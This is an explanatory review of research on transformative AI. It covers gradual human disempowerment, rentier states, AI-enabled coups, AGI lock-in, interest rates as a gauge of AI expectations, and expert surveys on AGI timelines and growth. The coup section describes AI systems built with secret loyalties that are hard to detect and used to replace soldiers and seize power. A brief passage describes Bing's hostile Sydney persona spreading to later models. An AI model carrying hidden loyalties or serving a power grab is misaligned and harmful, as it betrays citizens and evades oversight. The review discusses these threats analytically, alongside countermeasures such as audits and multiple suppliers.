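A long delay before automation is plausible for some jobs. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, such as visual inspection. It found that in many cases people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

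While the delay lasted, nurses and electricians would keep their wages and could still threaten to strike. Programmers and clerks would lose that leverage unless they retrained. Restrepo's supplementary jobs would provide income but little leverage, since a strike by musicians, for example, would not shut down power stations.

Catalini and colleagues reply to Restrepo that society would still need people, because human verification would remain a bottleneck. The people who checked AI's work would have real power, but they might be only a small part of the population.

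### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they needed taxes, skilled workers and willing soldiers. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that had to invest in education and became democracies about two generations later. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose less by neglecting schools or ignoring voters. If machines did the policing, it would no longer depend on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

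Oil states are the closest existing test of this argument. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets its income largely from sources such as oil and depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics, while the government can use its money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

The same countries also provide an objection to the argument. Kuwait's wealth comes mainly from oil, yet the country gives its citizens free schooling and health care, and many of them have government jobs. Norway uses its oil income to support generous public services and is still a democracy. Citizens can therefore keep their income and political rights even when their labour is no longer economically necessary.

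The Gulf monarchies and Norway support different predictions, however. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have high incomes and little control over their governments, which is close to relative disempowerment. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969. Established democracies might therefore keep their rights after automation, while people in autocracies might lose their best chance of gaining any. The evidence for this is limited, because political scientists dispute how much oil itself contributes to autocracy.

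The comparison with oil states probably understates how much leverage people could lose, because those states still need human soldiers and officials. But it may overstate how much power governments would gain, because oil revenue often goes straight to the state, while income from AI might go first to companies and their shareholders.

Pensioners also have incomes and votes without working, and they have great influence in many democracies, so people do not need jobs to matter in elections. But younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and most pensioners earned their claims through past work. If hardly anyone worked, pensions would lose that support, and people would depend more on their votes continuing to count.

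### Seizing power with fewer helpers

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without anyone intending it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider people who would use AI to seize power deliberately. Even dictators today rely on others, who may refuse to help. In August 1991, the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

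Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the likeliest plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

- Leaders could make AI workers loyal to them personally. A president might replace soldiers and officials with systems that never put the constitution first.
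- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. An AI company's chief executive might build them into systems that the army later buys.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful abilities. That might give them what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

For a coup, AI would have to replace only the army, the police and part of the civil service, so one could happen while most people still had jobs. There is good historical evidence that coups fail when soldiers refuse to take part. It is conjecture that AI could replace those soldiers and that a small group could control it without anyone stopping them. Chan and colleagues share the concern that automating state functions would let a leader take power with less human support, although they think the spread of AI might preserve some checks.

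Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the most advanced AI. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

### Culture

People have always had to pass on ideas themselves, so an idea that ruined every community that adopted it would usually disappear with those communities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this check on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems created, selected and spread much of culture, because such ideas could survive without human believers.

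Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then produce similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass between AI models through public text. But people did much of the spreading, the harm was small, and companies now usually modify their products to prevent such behaviour.

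People might have more culture to enjoy even if AI dominated it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which have better means of expression than ever but little influence over the states around them. Of their three cases, there is least evidence that people would lose control of culture, partly because it is hard to say what controlling a culture would mean.

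### Whether ownership, votes, laws or rival AIs would protect people

People might live well without wages if they owned capital or received a share of the new wealth. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that a small part of the rapidly growing output would be enough for shared prosperity. In the last row of the table above, replacing every worker's wage would take only 1% of output. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing its returns.

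Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could benefit from such payments but argue that payments do not give them control. If citizens lived on money from the state, the government would have economic leverage over them. Owning shares would leave people more independent, but property is only as secure as the courts and police that protect it. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats remained wealthy for generations, however, so the example is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become poor.

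People do not need a job to vote, either. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less as politicians rely on AI for advice and AI writes laws that few people can understand. But AI could also explain those laws to voters, and Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates to represent people's interests. There is no good evidence yet about which effect would be stronger.

Laws could reserve some roles for humans. Korinek and Suh modelled this with jobs such as judge and priest, and found that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines became able to do everything. Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules mostly as temporary measures, because firms have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them, and countries that keep people in charge may fall behind. But keeping human judges and legislators would cost much less than requiring human drivers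 and accountants, so the law might protect people's political roles for longer than their jobs.

Competing AI systems might also check one another, which would help prevent a coup. Davidson and colleagues want several suppliers for this reason. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition also pushes firms and states to replace people. Even if rivalry kept any one system from dominating, most people could still have little influence. Spreading advanced AI widely could therefore make a coup less likely while speeding up the gradual loss of control.

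*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead bring down governments or frighten off investors while AI companies still needed people to build chip factories and power stations. Voters would also have time to react. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Many countries eventually restricted smoking anyway, so that example shows only that companies can delay a response.

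Estimates of the danger vary widely because nobody has observed a society that could do without human labour. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result.

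### How long a change could last

Dictatorships have eventually weakened or changed because rulers die, successors have other aims and supporters defect. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove these sources of change. They claim that it would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly far into the future, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

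This claim is about what would be possible, not what must happen. It has some basis in how computers work, because software does not age and people can copy it exactly. An institution could keep its original AI system and compare later versions with it.

The claim is weaker if AI stores its values as people seem to, spread across many habits and intuitions, because new experiences might then gradually change those values. Restarting the system from the original copy would limit the drift, but a system that kept losing what it had learned might handle new situations badly. The institution would also have to survive rivals and rebellions, which would be much harder if it did not already control most of the world's military power.

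Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists institutions enforced by AGI among several developments that could have extremely persistent effects. The author thinks these developments are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes but is not very confident that they will have such lasting effects. AGI enforcement could also preserve a constitution that guarantees everyone a vote and an income, if people adopted it while they still had the power to insist on it.

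## What markets, economists and forecasters expect

Sceptics can object that people with money or a reputation at stake do not act as if a transformation were near. Anyone who knew that the economy was about to grow by 30% a year could make a fortune. Bond traders lose money when they misjudge growth, yet they don't trade as if they expect such growth. Most economists forecast growth close to its historical trend.

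### Why expected growth would raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income. Fewer lenders and more borrowers push the rate up. Economists summarise this in a simple rule:

real interest rate = impatience + coefficient × expected growth of consumption

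Impatience is the return people demand for waiting even if they expect no growth. The coefficient measures how quickly extra spending loses value to people as they get richer.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this rule to AI. With impatience at 1% and a coefficient of 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, gives 31%. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%.

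Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save money they may not live to spend. In the rule, it has the same effect as greater impatience. Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Fear of a disaster that people expect to survive can instead lower rates, because they save for its aftermath.

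Interest rates should therefore rise whether investors hope for abundance or fear extinction, which makes them a better gauge of investors' expectations about AI than share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, a government might seize an AI company's profits, and some leading developers are not publicly traded. Higher interest rates also reduce what future profits are worth today.

Chow and colleagues tested the rule using real rates from bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also compared real rates with professional growth forecasts across many more countries. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.2 to 1 point higher, or about half a point on average. Even at half a point, a rise in expected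 growth from 2% to 30% would add about 14 points to real rates. But expected growth explained only 1 to 27% of the variation in rates, so other factors matter a great deal.

At the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They estimated that if markets were wrong, investors could gain at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone.

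### What a low rate can rule out

The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth and expect it to start at once. Hardly anyone believes that, so it is more useful to estimate the effect of a smaller chance.

A bond might pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. If AI has made everyone extremely rich by then, or killed everyone, the $1,000 will be worth almost nothing to its owner. An investor who sees a 10% chance of this, and otherwise expects ordinary growth, will pay at most about 10% less for the bond. That discount raises the yearly return by only about 0.35 percentage points over the 30 years. The table shows the most that different beliefs could raise interest rates in this way.

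| Chance of abundance or extinction before the bond pays | Rise in the 10-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

The American 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% by December, for reasons that had little to do with AI. A 30% chance of transformation would cause a smaller move than that, so 30-year rates can't distinguish a small chance from none. Davidson's central estimate, a chance of about 25% by 2100, would be almost undetectable in them.

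Ten-year rates are a sharper test. If investors thought there was a 50% chance of a transformation within a decade, those rates should be about seven percentage points higher, and they have not risen by anything close to that. The evidence most strongly supports the point Chow and colleagues emphasised, that investors do not believe the very shortest forecasts.

### Whether markets would get it right

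Markets are good at pricing things that happen often, because traders who misjudge them lose money and learn. No trader has lived through a tenfold rise in the economic growth rate, and professional investors could all be relying on the same historical data, which include no such rise.

A few investors who knew better might also be unable to correct the price. Suppose a trader bets against 30-year bonds that make a single payment at maturity, when the real rate is 2%. If other investors change their minds and the rate rises to 4%, the bonds lose about 44% of their value and the trader profits. But if the others don't change their minds until growth has already exploded, the trader has to finance the bet for years and may run out of money first. The winnings would then arrive when everyone was rich, or not at all, so someone who expects a transformation has less to gain from this bet than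 from an ordinary one.

A further objection is that the gains may go to a few people. Everyone else would then have no reason to save less, and might save more if they feared for their jobs. Chow and colleagues reply that prices depend mostly on wealthy investors, and that 30% growth could not happen without benefits across the economy. Their reply is less convincing if the people who hold safe bonds are not the ones who get rich. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

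Maresca (2025) found the opposite in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. Maresca assumed that each household's share of future AI labour would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. So even the direction of the effect depends on assumptions about who will own AI.

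New products could also weaken the link. If AI creates wonderful products that nobody can buy today, an extra dollar may stay valuable even to very rich people, who would then have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, but it does not apply when people expect AI to cause extinction.

Uncertainty about growth can also hold rates down, because people save in case things turn out badly. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from the scale of investment in AI that long-term growth should average about 7% a year, with high risk. At that growth rate, the simple rule gives a real rate of 8%, but in their model the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Their result also counters the claim that nobody with money at stake expects a large change, since technology companies are spending their own money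 on AI. However, a company may invest heavily because it fears losing to a rival, even if it doubts that economic growth will speed up.

### How rates have moved since 2020

Real interest rates have risen from their low point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that many estimates of the US natural rate are about one percentage point higher than in 2020. The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed.

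Their evidence suggests that growing belief in transformative AI did not cause the rise, although it could have produced one of that size. Over the three days around each important AI release, the natural rate fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on which of four estimates they used. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise and news about monetary policy explained none, and they call the rest a puzzle.

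Interest rates in 2026 also look too low to reflect even a much smaller change than the one AI-safety researchers expect. American output per hour grew by 3.6% a year in the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, up from 1.7% before it. Klein (2026) used that precedent in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, published in August, to argue that real rates were lower than they would be if another sustained boom were coming.

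The most detailed study of AI releases, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell similarly, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Andrews and Farboodi judged whether each release was good news about AI progress by checking whether Metaculus forecasters then expected general AI sooner or later than before. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected it sooner. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the overall result held up within 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not within 30.

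The simple rule fits this result poorly. Taken literally, it implies that a typical release cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made investors think that extreme outcomes were less likely. In the first case, thirty releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe during an AI investment boom. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. Good news about AI may shift wealth away from the people who buy safe bonds, increase saving by the rich, or make government debt safer by improving the public finances.

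The type of model may matter as well. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models, whose weights companies keep private, and rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download. The two effects could partly cancel out in the overall level of rates.

These studies suggest that investors pay attention to AI progress, but they don't show that investors expect explosive growth. They also weaken the argument that low interest rates mean investors expect little from AI, because good news about AI may lower rates.

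### When forecasters expect AGI

Surveys measure expectations more directly than interest rates do. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. It also surveys superforecasters.

The institute reported answers from April and May in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI arrived by then, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

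In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities. Benchmarks cover only part of professional work, so the same experts may be less wrong about AGI.

AI researchers' forecasts have also moved earlier, and they depend heavily on the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023 when unaided machines would be better than people at every task. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2060 in the first survey and by 2047 in the second. When the 2023 survey asked instead when every occupation could be fully automated, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a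 settled view.

### What economists expect to follow

Experts can expect AGI by 2050 without expecting explosive growth afterwards. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people first how likely different rates of AI progress were, and then how each would affect the American economy. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

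In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%.

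When people took all the scenarios into account, every group's median forecast was growth of about 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium term and 1.7% over the long term. If AI accounts for the difference, even these economists expect it to add far more to annual growth than Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1 percentage points.

In the rapid scenario, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% by 2050, and the experts as a whole about 4%. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% for 25 years would leave output about 27% higher, which is a large gain by ordinary standards but tiny compared with the industrial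 revolution.

The forecasts are probably this modest because economists doubt that AI's abilities will quickly turn into output. The economists surveyed justified their overall forecasts with historical growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population and possible shortages of infrastructure, among other reasons. Bias among the organisers is an unlikely explanation, since Open Philanthropy paid for the survey and its authors include Halperin, from the interest-rate papers, and Trammell, who co-wrote the review of growth models in which full automation makes growth explode.

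The rapid scenario also falls short of what the models of explosive growth require, because people are still better at some tasks, and those tasks could limit growth. A median can also fail to reflect a belief that extreme outcomes are possible. An economist who saw a 10% chance of 30% growth, and otherwise expected 3%, would have a median forecast of 3% but an average of 5.7%. Karger and colleagues found that people considered a much wider range of outcomes plausible in the rapid scenario.

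They also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. The panel's poor record on benchmarks is therefore only limited evidence about its growth forecasts. If economists have been too cautious about AI capabilities, they should give the rapid scenario a probability above 14%. But their own answers imply that even if they were certain of it, their growth forecast would rise by only about one percentage point. Nobody has yet been able to test their forecasts of what happens after rapid progress.
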